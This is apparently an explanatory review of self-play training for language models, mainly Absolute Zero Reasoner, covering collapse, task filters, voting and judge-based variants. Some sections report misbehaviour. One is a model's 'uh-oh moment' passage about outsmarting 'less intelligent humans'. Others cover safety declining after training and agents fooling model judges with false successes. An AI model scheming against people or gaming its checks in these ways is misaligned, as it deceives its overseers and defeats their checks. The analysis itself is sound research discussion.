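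AlphaZero also needed people to supply the rules of Go, and the Python executor plays a similar part in AZR. But AlphaZero's network started from random parameters, as did the models in Levine's self-play experiment. AZR couldn't start from random parameters, because a model that had never read any code would almost never write a valid Python program and would get stuck filling the first buffer.

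## What makes the loop collapse or produce worrying output?

Researchers say self-play has collapsed when the model goes on writing tasks, answering them and updating its parameters, but the training no longer helps and may undo earlier gains. In some cases the tasks become useless, for example because they are all impossible or all needlessly complicated. In others the solver's answers come to agree with each other without being correct. Zhao and colleagues mention only "potential collapse" in AZR, when they favoured recent examples in the proposer's prompt. A later group deliberately induced collapse to find out what causes it.

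### Training without a filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stability of a self-play loop depends more on its rewards or on the filter that admits tasks to training. The researchers, from UC Santa Barbara and Cisco Research, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, for up to 700 steps. As in AZR, the same model set the tasks and solved them.

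The main task was the same as AZR's deduction task, predicting what a Python program outputs. A second task used a tiny made-up language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, `ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), ADD(x, y))` gives x − y if x is greater than y, and x + y otherwise. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, so the order of a set or the way Python displays decimals can't affect the answer. The untrained model already answered 53% of the test questions correctly, so Pu and colleagues overstate when they describe this language as free of pretraining knowledge.

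With the filter on, a Python program had to run without an error and give the same output twice. An expression in the small language had to give a result for all 25 combinations of x and y from −2 to 2. With the filter off, every proposal the software could read went into training.

The solver's reward came in two versions. One was 1 if the answer matched the true output and 0 otherwise. The other rewarded self-consistency. The model answered each question 16 times, and an answer that appeared k times earned k/16, whether or not it matched the true output. The proposer's reward was always one minus the solver's accuracy over eight attempts, but the researchers measured this accuracy against either the true output or the output the proposer had predicted.

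| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | true output | true output | 71% | 61% |
| On | true output | agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | own prediction | agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | true output | true output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | own prediction | true output | 0.6% | 58% |
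| Off | true output | agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | own prediction | agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Every version learned when the filter was on. Without it, Python accuracy fell below 1% regardless of the rewards used, and scores on separate tests of input prediction and code generation also collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable, and that none of the rewards they tested could do so without one.

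The second half of that conclusion holds only for Python. In the small language, solvers that learned from true outputs stayed near their starting score without the filter. The researchers' explanation is that the language can't produce an ambiguous output, so there is less for the filter to remove. With 150 test questions, the sampling error is about 4 points, so scores of 50% and 58% are both consistent with no change.

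The experiment also leaves out AZR's learnability reward. A reward of one minus the solver's accuracy is highest, at 1, for a task the solver never gets right, so without a filter the proposer gains by writing programs that nobody could answer. AZR gives such tasks zero reward. That rule alone might have kept out much of the junk, but not all of it, because a program that returns the result of a coin toss would still receive about 0.5 on average.

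### How a wrong answer takes over

Solvers that learned from true outputs failed on Python because the training pool filled up with programs whose outputs depended on things the solver couldn't see, such as the random seed behind Python's hashes. The reward therefore carried little information. That explains why the solver stopped learning, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall from 14% to under 1%. Pu and colleagues don't specify which answer, if any, counted as correct for a program that crashed. If all crashes shared one correct answer, a solver that learned to give it every time would fail on ordinary programs.

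Solvers that learned from agreement failed in a different way. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 7, and 10 of the 16 attempts answer 0 while 6 answer 7. Each 0 earns 10/16, or 0.625, and each 7 earns 6/16, or 0.375. The researchers used GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question, so the advantages are

+0.77 for the wrong answer and −1.29 for the correct one

Training makes the answer 0 more likely, and 13 of the next 16 attempts may give it. Once all 16 give it, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so nothing pushes the model away from the wrong answer.

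Pu and colleagues tracked this process by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the filter, the difference reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that the solver's answers agreed almost completely but were almost all wrong.

Filtering the tasks surprisingly prevents this, even though a solver that answered 0 to every question would earn the full agreement reward on valid programs too. The filter evidently kept the model from drifting to such an answer during these runs, perhaps because the most common answer to a clear question is more often right. The runs also used a KL penalty, which AZR lacks, to keep the model near its starting point. The filter was therefore "enough to keep training stable" for several hundred steps under these settings, but it may not be enough for much longer runs.

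Errors in a model's own answers can also build up gradually. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested EasyRL, a method that trains a model on its own unverified labels. A 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds, but later rounds added little or lowered it. They suspect that accumulated label errors caused the later results.

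### Why access to true answers sped up the collapse

Two of the unfiltered Python runs rewarded the solver for agreement. The run that scored the proposer against true outputs collapsed sooner than the run that used the proposer's own predictions. One would expect true answers to help, so Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain it roughly as follows:

1. The proposer's reward depends on each program's true output, so the proposer learns to write clean programs with a definite output.
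2. On clean programs, the solver's 16 attempts settle easily on one answer.
3. The solver earns its reward for agreeing, whether or not the answer is right. The true output affects only the proposer's reward, so it never corrects the solver.
4. Training strengthens the shared answer, and the solver reaches complete agreement in fewer steps than it would on a messier set of tasks.

The reward formula seems to push further in the same direction. The proposer earns the maximum reward when all eight of the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer, because the solver's accuracy is then zero. The solver also gains by staying confidently wrong on these tasks. AZR's reward would be zero for them, which should weaken this incentive.

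The evidence for the paradox is fairly weak, resting mainly on the speed of two runs that reached the same result. The final scores in the small language are evidence against it, with 38% for the proposer that had true outputs and 18% for the one that didn't. The researchers also argue that agreement is easiest on *ambiguous* tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the second step. The fix is much clearer than the mechanism, since the same pair of rewards reached 67% with the filter on.

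### How much can the filter let through?

Pu and colleagues then loosened the filter so that it admitted every valid program and also admitted each failed program with a fixed probability. In these runs, the solver's reward was based on agreement and the proposer's on its own predictions, so neither reward depended on true outputs.

A 5% leak lowered Python accuracy only slightly, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but it widened the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. Python accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak but fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak.

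With the 40% leak, this loss did not show up in the average the researchers also kept over a mixture of tasks. That average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, and it fell below the starting value only with a 70% leak. A developer who watched only general benchmarks could therefore go on training a model that had already lost the skill it was practising. Yu and colleagues raise a similar concern that biases from a loop's first examples can grow for some time before they affect outside tests.

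The exact thresholds are less certain. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. The model's accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but at step 500 it was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the strict run. A 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. A later leak could be more damaging, but it is at least as likely that runs with the same settings vary a lot.

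The model stopped improving even with a perfect filter. In the run with true outputs in both rewards, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until step 440 as the solver reused old problems, and then levelled off. In the leak test's strict run, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the training pool by the end. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of new problems at the right difficulty, since letting in more failed programs didn't help. They suggest occasionally adding outside problems, though the method would then no longer train without outside data.

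### What this means for AZR

AZR matches the first trained row of the table: its validation step runs each program twice, and both of its rewards use true outputs. That combination had the highest Python accuracy of the seven, which supports AZR's design. The experiment also suggests that the validation step may matter more than the details of the reward for keeping the loop working.

Pu and colleagues did not test AZR. They used a different base model, one type of task at a time, GRPO instead of TRR++, and batches of 8 questions instead of 64. Their leak thresholds don't carry over to AZR either. AZR's check can miss programs whose output depends on the order of strings in a set, but these are probably rare. AZR's solver also learns from true outputs, and nobody has measured how large a leak such a solver can tolerate. Turning off the determinism check in AZR's released code would test this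 directly.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats stability as the central issue in self-play and describes collapse as the default when either the filter or the link between reward and truth fails. The table supports only the claim about the filter, because with valid tasks, rewards that never used a true output still produced 67%.

A strict filter also doesn't remove tasks that are valid but useless, such as the convoluted theorems that Bailey and colleagues saw when they removed the Guide. AZR's validation would accept Python tasks that are just as convoluted and useless.

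### Falling entropy

A solver that gives the same wrong answer 16 times is an extreme case of a model losing variety. Entropy measures how much variety remains. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If two tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a 99% probability and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06, and if the next token is certain, the entropy is zero. A model's entropy is the average over all the tokens it writes.

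Entropy fell during AZR training in both coder models that Chae and colleagues studied, though more slowly when the proposer was frozen. They also found that entropy stayed higher in the proposer than in the solver at both model sizes. This difference may come more from the tasks than from the training, because a model can write a new program in many ways but has little choice about what comes next when it traces an existing one.

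Entropy can fall without the loop collapsing, because a model that has learned to solve a problem should be more certain of its answer. But entropy doesn't measure whether that certainty is justified, and a solver that is certain about everything causes trouble for the proposer.

When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with a method called CISPO, the entropy, or variety, of its outputs dropped rapidly, and it began to solve each theorem either every time or never. The proposer earns nothing in either case, so it had almost no reward left to learn from. With a different training formula, the solver's entropy stayed stable. The researchers suspect that this link between the solver's entropy and the proposer's reward is key to making self-play work.

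AZR has the same weakness. If all 64 valid proposals of one type earn zero, the proposer learns nothing from them, and if only one earns something, that lucky task dominates the proposer's update. The published runs show no sign of reaching this stage, since the larger models were still improving after 200 steps, but a much longer run would be at greater risk.

Bailey and colleagues suggest a KL penalty or an entropy bonus as protection. AZR has no KL penalty and only a small entropy bonus. Chae and colleagues suggest encouraging more variety in the proposals, though Zhao and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they rewarded variety.

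### The "uh-oh moment"

The best-known worrying output from AZR is a few lines that the Llama-3.1-8B version wrote at step 132, while planning a deduction task in the proposer role. The model set out to design a convoluted function that would "keep machine learning models such as Snippi guessing". It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and it dedicated the work to "the brains behind the future". Zhao and colleagues named this the "uh-oh moment". They report seeing several concerning passages from the Llama model and print this one.

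Much of the passage echoes the proposer's prompt, which describes an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject" and so already sets up a contest of intelligence between a puzzle's writer and its solver. The passage is also phrased as an instruction. It begins with "Design" and refers to "your peers", as if the model were rewriting its prompt more dramatically instead of making a plan. This was also the weak model that invented "codecandide". It had written up to 25,344 proposals by step 132, so a few strange ones are to be expected.

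Still, the prompt doesn't mention machines, less intelligent humans or outsmarting anyone. The passage also fairly describes what the reward encourages, since the proposer earns more when the solver usually fails. AZR's reward doesn't discourage such text, because the executor checks only the program and its input. If the resulting task earned a good reward, training would have made every token of the response more likely, including the remark about humans. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the task earned a good reward.

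The echo explanation is more convincing. A model with a hidden aim would probably act on it somewhere, and here the model only produced the kind of puzzle people had asked for. Running the same prompt many times on the untrained Llama model would help test this. If similar remarks were just as common before training, self-play didn't cause them, but if they became more common as training went on, the passage would deserve more concern.

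Zhao and colleagues treat it as a reason for caution. They list as a limitation that they did not address how to manage a system of self-improving parts safely. They conclude that Absolute Zero needs fewer people to write tasks but "still necessitates oversight due to lingering safety concerns", and they call for work on training methods that take safety into account.

### Does training on self-set tasks make a model less safe?

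One odd passage is weak evidence of how a model treats its users. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied random rewards, later tested this directly on four of the released AZR models, the plain and coder versions of Qwen2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's responses to harmful requests before and after AZR training, using tests that included HarmBench, with 400 requests, and SALAD-Bench, with more than 21,000. Other models judged whether each response was safe. The share of safe responses fell in all four models.

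The researchers also ran AZR training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models and repeated the HarmBench test every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually throughout.

Shao and colleagues looked through the problems and solutions from one run and found only harmless coding exercises. They then used the correct solutions for supervised fine-tuning of the original coder model. This reduced safety more than self-play did, with the fine-tuned model giving safe responses 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the model trained by self-play. They conclude that the pressure of training for a task probably matters more than the content of the data. This fits the finding by Chae and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning changes more of a model's parameters than AZR does.

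That result makes self-play seem less likely to be the specific cause. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and Shao and colleagues cite this as a likely parallel. They did not compare self-play with ordinary RLVR on coding problems written by people. If ordinary RLVR caused an equally large decline, the decline would be a side effect of narrow training in general.

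AZR begins from base models, which have not been through the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Some of their responses may have been judged safe only because they were rambling or useless. A model that got better at answering questions would then look less safe without having become less cautious. This can't be the whole explanation, because the coder models also refused fewer requests for malicious code in a separate test that counted refusals.

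The damage was hard to repair afterwards. Shao and colleagues briefly trained the plain 7-billion-parameter AZR model on 1,000 safety examples from an outside data set. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-play. If those figures come from HarmBench, the gain is 13 requests out of 400, so chance could account for much of it.

They also recommend testing a model for safety before accepting an update, keeping a log of changes, and being able to return to an earlier version. For AZR, the testing would take little extra compute. Ten training steps involve up to 19,200 responses, so running all 400 HarmBench requests after every tenth step would add about 2% to the number of responses. The Llama model behind the "uh-oh moment" would be an obvious one to test, since Shao and colleagues tested only AZR models built on Qwen.

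## Can the loop work where running code cannot check the answer?

Wired reported in January 2026 that AZR works only on problems with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Learn By Asking Themselves Questions*, the researchers might later extend it to agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or doing office chores. A model might then have to judge whether the agent acted correctly. That would be a large change, because the code executor is AZR's only source of outside correction.

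The article adds that such a method could in theory take models beyond human teaching, and quotes Zilong Zheng: "Once we have that it's kind of a way to reach superintelligence." This assumes that the gains would continue far beyond 500 steps, that the proposer would keep finding tasks that are useful as well as hard, and that skill at checkable tasks would carry over to other tasks. It also assumes that marking would stay reliable on tasks too hard for people to mark. Python can mark such tasks when they involve code, since it returns the right output even for a program that nobody could trace by hand. It is much less clear what could mark them in other subjects.

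### Taking a vote

Without an answer key, the loop can ask the solver the same question several times and treat its most common answer as correct. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics. It takes turns training two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. *R-Zero* keeps a question for training only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one. The Challenger earns the most reward when half of the answers match, a target that Chae and colleagues tried in AZR without benefit. It loses reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.

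A vote finds the right answer when wrong attempts give different answers, but if many attempts make the same mistake, that mistake can win, as it did in the unfiltered self-play runs that rewarded agreement. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and all wrong attempts give the same answer. The right answer then wins only about 27% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

Even so, R-Zero held up well against AZR in Huang and colleagues' own comparison. These are average scores on seven mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning:

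| Starting model | Maths: untrained | AZR | R-Zero | General: untrained | AZR | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 11.7 | 18.4 | 23.0 |

R-Zero leads AZR in mathematics partly because it practises mathematics, while AZR practises Python. Its result is more impressive when compared with training on human data. Qwen3-4B averaged 50.5 after training on human-labelled mathematics problems, only 0.6 points above R-Zero.

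The trouble came with longer training. Huang and colleagues checked samples of the voted answers against those of a stronger model, Gemini. They also tried a version in which one model played both roles, as in AZR:

| Solver's training step | Two models: maths score | Voted answers correct | One model: maths score | Voted answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
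| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over the first three stages. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on GPT-4o's judgments, but the labels clearly got worse as the questions got harder.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. The two-model version scored best when about half its labels were correct, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on its own output also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases. Larger models also declined, but later than smaller ones.

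The one-model results matter for AZR because it also uses one model to set and solve problems. Huang and colleagues think that a model answering its own questions shares the biases in those questions and becomes overconfident. AZR's model may well have the same biases, but they can't change the reference answers, because Python supplies them. Sharing one model between the roles is therefore much safer when an executor supplies the answers than when a vote does.

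### When agreement is wrong

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind INFUSER, also used a vote, for arithmetic and algebra. The only input to their system, SQLM, is a prompt naming a topic. One model writes a question and answers it four times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. As proposer, the model also earns 1 unless all four answers agree or all four differ.

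One of the paper's own examples shows what can go wrong. At step 20 the proposer wrote

384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111

The solver worked out that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts also dropped the fraction, the vote would reward the mistake. A Python executor would have returned the right number, so a vote isn't necessary for arithmetic like this.

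Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and compared it with a version that earned its reward only for using the right format:

| Test | Untrained | Format reward only | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

They conclude that the gains are genuine improvements in reasoning. That is convincing for multiplication, but in algebra the format reward alone produced about 70% of the gain. The algebra test has only 100 questions, so the rest of the gain is about five answers. The scores are also the best each run reached on the test during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

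*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets the solver check its calculations by writing Python in the middle of an answer. A sandbox runs the code and returns the result. The final answer still counts as correct only if it matches the vote. Training gives less weight to questions on which the vote was close, and the proposer gets extra reward when the solver runs code.

Agent0's average mathematics scores were higher than those of AZR and R-Zero:

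| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Untrained, with code interpreter | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| AZR | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Agent0 | 52.5 | 58.2 |

Agent0 gains 8.3 and 5.0 points over its fairest baseline, the untrained model with an interpreter. On the larger model, the interpreter alone was slightly better than AZR training. AZR's solver never learns to call a tool, so comparing it with Agent0 doesn't show that training with a vote works better than training with code execution. Many of AZR's individual scores are also identical to those in *R-Zero*, so the two papers' tables are probably not independent tests of AZR.

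A Python interpreter can catch a mistake in a calculation but not a misunderstanding of the problem. If the model sets up the wrong equation for a word problem, Python will solve that equation correctly, and the model's attempts may agree on the wrong answer more often than before.

Xia and colleagues found that the average number of tool calls per task in Agent0 rose from 1.65 to 2.60 over three rounds. Some of this increase probably reflects tasks that need more calculation, but training also rewarded the proposer directly for tool calls. When the proposer was left untrained, the mathematics average fell to 46.8, below the untrained model's 49.2. R-Zero lost only 1.6 points on the same base model without a trained Challenger, so the drop may be due more to Agent0's design than to voting.

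### Tests that the model writes

In programming, checking a solution is usually easier than producing one, a difference called the generator-verifier gap. For coding tasks, SQLM therefore replaces the vote with five unit tests, each an input with the expected output. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct's accuracy on 123 contest problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%, or about nine more problems.

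This looks much like AZR's induction task, but the expected outputs are less reliable because SQLM's proposer writes them itself, whereas AZR gets them by running a program. If one of the proposer's five outputs is wrong, a correct solution passes only four tests and earns 0.8. The proposer earns the full reward of 1, because the solver passed some of the tests but not all of them. The system therefore rewards the proposer for a wrong test as if it had written a usefully difficult problem.

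*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) applies a more careful version of the loop to tool use. The model first explores the tools, then writes an instruction, a function that checks the result, an example solution and some examples of failure. Filtering can then reject any task whose check rejects the example solution or accepts one of the failures. This catches many careless checks, but the same model writes every part and could misunderstand the task in the same way throughout.

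*Propose, Solve, Verify* uses formal verification, which proves that a program meets a precise specification. The paper describes unit tests as brittle and prone to spreading errors. A proof can cover every permitted input, whereas AZR's induction check covers ten. But a program can meet its specification and still be useless if the specification is wrong.

### Breaking and repairing real software

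Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), the method in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, keeps execution as the judge but moves the loop into real software projects. One model alternately breaks a project and repairs it:

1. The model explores the project and finds out how to run its tests.
2. It writes one change that breaks the code and another that removes or weakens tests, so that the break goes unnoticed.
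3. Software checks that the original code passed the tests, that enough of them now fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.
4. In its other role, the model receives the broken project and the missing test changes, and has to make the tests pass.

Before grading a repair, the system restores the original test files, so the model can't succeed by editing them. It also deletes the project's version history, where the model could look up the original code.

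This system adapts its reward from AZR's. A valid bug earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, but it earns −0.8 if all attempts succeed or all fail. An invalid bug earns −1. The reward is positive only when fewer than about 56% of repair attempts succeed, so the system pushes towards hard tasks more strongly than AZR does.

SSR raised scores by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests built on real software problems. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version that learned from human descriptions of bugs and human-chosen tests in the same projects. SSR also improved at handling bug reports in ordinary language, which it had not seen in training. This is probably the strongest evidence that AZR's approach can work on more than short puzzles.

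It also gives up some independence from human work, because people wrote the projects. The researchers see this as an advantage. They compare AZR to a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person could learn every detail of Python but not the knowledge in real software projects that doesn't follow from the rules of the language.

Even in real projects, a simple prompt led the model to make mostly superficial one-line bugs, so the researchers told it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes a related problem, in which bugs drift towards forms that fail tests but don't resemble real mistakes. Its method uses a small reference set of bugs. The bug-writer gets a higher reward for bugs that resemble them, and the solver practises on some of them directly. This raised the average repair rate by 7 percentage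 points over ordinary self-play, but by only 3.4 points on bugs that came from people.

### A model as the judge

Web browsing is harder because a website has no test suite for the user's request. *BrowserForge* (2026) comes close to the arrangement that Wired described, but uses it to produce training examples. A large model reads a web page, suggests three tasks and chooses the one that looks most feasible. An agent then carries out the task, and a verification component decides whether the agent has finished. The prompt excludes tasks that need an account or a payment, which rules out many of the chores people would most like to delegate.

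*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) uses a language model to judge a web agent's work from the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, the structure of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. The model assesses whether the agent succeeded, repeated actions without making progress, caused side effects or took an inefficient route. Some tasks come with hints about what counts as success.

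These are sensible questions, but the judge has incomplete evidence for answering them. If the agent changed a setting halfway through, the change may not appear in either screenshot. The judge also sees the agent's reasoning, which describes what happened in a favourable way. In a training loop, actions that only looked successful would get the same reward as actions that succeeded, and the agent could learn to produce more of these false successes.

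Answers are easier to check in search tasks, because a document can support them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents without a prepared set of questions and reports that they match or outperform strong supervised systems. In *SearchMaster* (2026), the model builds each question from a document together with a chain of evidence, and a frozen copy of the initial model acts as verifier. Because the verifier is frozen, training can't make it more lenient. It also can't improve, so it may become unreliable as the questions get harder.

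*MM-Zero* (2026) also extends the loop to images. One role invents a visual idea and a question, another writes code that draws the image, and a third answers the question. Running the code shows that it draws an image, but not that the image matches the idea or that the question has one clear answer.

Creative writing and conversation are harder still. Huang and colleagues consider them beyond R-Zero because they lack clear standards of correctness. *G-Zero* (2026) addresses open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that develops alongside the other two roles. A judge that learns could keep up with the solver, but it could also learn the solver's mistakes.

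### Starting from random parameters

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Levine and co-authors still run programs but remove almost everything else from the loop. The learner predicts the output of the generator's programs byte by byte. That output is both the exercise and the answer, so no separate check is needed.

The machine has eight basic instructions for moving along a row of cells, changing their values, looping, and reading or printing a byte. Ten shortcuts stand for common combinations. Every string of instructions runs, so an untrained generator can't get stuck writing invalid programs.

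The generator needs a reward that separates useful programs from merely difficult ones. Random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, but they teach nothing. The reward is therefore

r = |g · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the output would push the learner's parameters. θ_now is the learner's current parameters, θ_past is its parameters from halfway back through training, and P scales each parameter by the size of the step the optimiser would currently take. The reward is high when practice on the output would move the parameters strongly in the direction they have been moving. A sequence the learner has mastered barely moves them, and random noise moves them in no consistent direction.

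This comes closer to measuring learning than AZR's solve rate does. The researchers also tried a seemingly more direct reward, the actual fall in the learner's error after an update, but it gave much worse results, partly because some runs became unstable.

They measured success in bits per byte, where lower is better and a learner that knows nothing scores 8. These results are for learners with one million parameters:

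| Data | After training on random programs | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Formal proofs | 7.39 | 3.38 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Small colour photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

A score of 5.34 is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes instead of 256, so the learner has found some structure in text but is far from able to write it. Much of the improvement could come from simple rules. Copying recent bytes, for example, works well on the melody data because a held note repeats the same byte.

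Other tests suggest that it learned more than copying. Given enough examples in its input, the learner could reverse a string or look up a value in a list almost perfectly. It also learned to add two numbers from examples, getting the lower half of the binary digits right before the upper half. By round 512, the generator had found programs for Fibonacci and geometric sequences, whereas a search of 164 million random programs found none.

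A 24.4-million-parameter model trained first through self-play also needed 35% fewer tokens to finish training on natural audio, and 28% fewer on images, than one that started from random parameters. These figures exclude the self-play itself, and the difference in final quality was small.

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the smallest AZR model. The researchers also used web text and DNA to choose training settings, but never to update the models. On text and code, practice on artificial grammars designed by people worked better than self-play. Like AZR, the method can't teach a model new facts about the world.

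### What each substitute loses

Execution gives AZR an answer that doesn't depend on the model's beliefs and doesn't become less accurate as the model trains. The alternatives give up different parts of this:

| Substitute or extension | What it loses compared with AZR's check |
|---|---|
| Vote among the solver's answers | Independence from the solver, since a shared mistake becomes the answer key |
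| Unit tests written by the proposer | Protection from the proposer's own mistakes |
| Formal verification | Nothing in rigour, but each task needs a precise specification |
| Tests in real software projects | Freedom from human-made material, and any check on behaviour the tests miss |
| A frozen model as judge | Exact marking, and reliability on tasks beyond the judge's ability |
| A judge that trains with the solver | Exact marking, and a standard that stays fixed during training |
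| Predicting the output of random-start programs | Nothing in correctness, but the exercises are much further from tasks people want done |
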